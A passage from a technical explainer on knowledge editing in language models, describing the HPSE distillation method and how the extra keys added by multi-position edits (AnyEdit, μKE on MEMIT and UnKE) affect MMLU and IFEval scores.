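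Liu and colleagues' method, HPSE, changes what the model trains on. The unedited model, with the passage in its prompt, is the teacher. The edited model generates an answer without the passage, and wherever the teacher assigns a high probability to a token that the edited model assigns a low probability, the teacher's token replaces the edited model's. The edited model then trains to match the teacher's probabilities along this mixed text, and also trains on the passage itself.

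The replacements matter because the edited model is unlikely to produce new facts on its own. If it gives each token of a fact a probability of at most 0.1, it gets the first three tokens right in at most one attempt in a thousand, so without replacements it would rarely be trained on the rest of the fact. In one experiment, the teacher supplied 26.8% of the tokens at first and 1.7% by the third round.

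The gain in combining facts was large for LoRA, but the best result in the table is only a little over half. Fine-tuning one MLP layer with the same training raised the score from 5.3 to just 8.7. This training does not require vectors at chosen positions. The results suggest that usable knowledge depends on practising the facts in many contexts, which recitation does not provide.

### Side effects of additional keys

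Every edited position adds a key, and each key can respond to text unrelated to the passage. The unwanted effects add up, as they do when an editor inserts many separate facts. If each key responds noticeably at one in a thousand positions in ordinary text, a single key would respond by mistake about once in every two 500-token texts, and twelve keys would together do so about six times in each text.

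A key taken from inside a passage may resemble keys from unrelated text, because a fixed cut can fall on a comma or a common word. MEMIT's formula reduces the weight of common directions but does not remove them. However, the vector at that position also reflects the forty or eighty tokens before it, which ordinary text will not repeat, so the key may be more distinctive than the word alone suggests.

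Su and colleagues tested the edited models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions. The IFEval results use the stricter scoring.

| Edit | MMLU, Llama3-8B | IFEval, Llama3-8B | MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 70.2 |
| AnyEdit on MEMIT | 65.8 | 64.2 | 72.2 | 65.6 |
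| μKE on MEMIT | 65.6 | 63.0 | 71.6 | 60.9 |
| AnyEdit on UnKE | 65.7 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 70.9 |
| μKE on UnKE | 65.0 | 69.1 | 73.3 | 70.6 |

General knowledge barely declined, but models edited with MEMIT's formula followed instructions less well. The drop was largest for μKE on Qwen, where 20-token chunks gave it about two and a half times as many keys as AnyEdit. That fits the idea that more keys cause more accidental responses, though the two methods also optimise their vectors differently. Training the whole layer on the same kinds of chunks avoided the drop, probably because its loss penalises changes to ordinary instructions and answers.

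Liu and colleagues measured much heavier damage to some models. After edits with AnyEdit, MMLU accuracy was 67.0% for Qwen2.5 but 37.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.2% for Qwen3-8B, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. AlphaEdit, which edits one position, did just as badly on Qwen3 and worse on Llama, so the additional keys cannot fully explain the damage. A direct test would edit the same passage with the same method and norm limit, vary only the number of positions, and count how often unrelated text activates each key.
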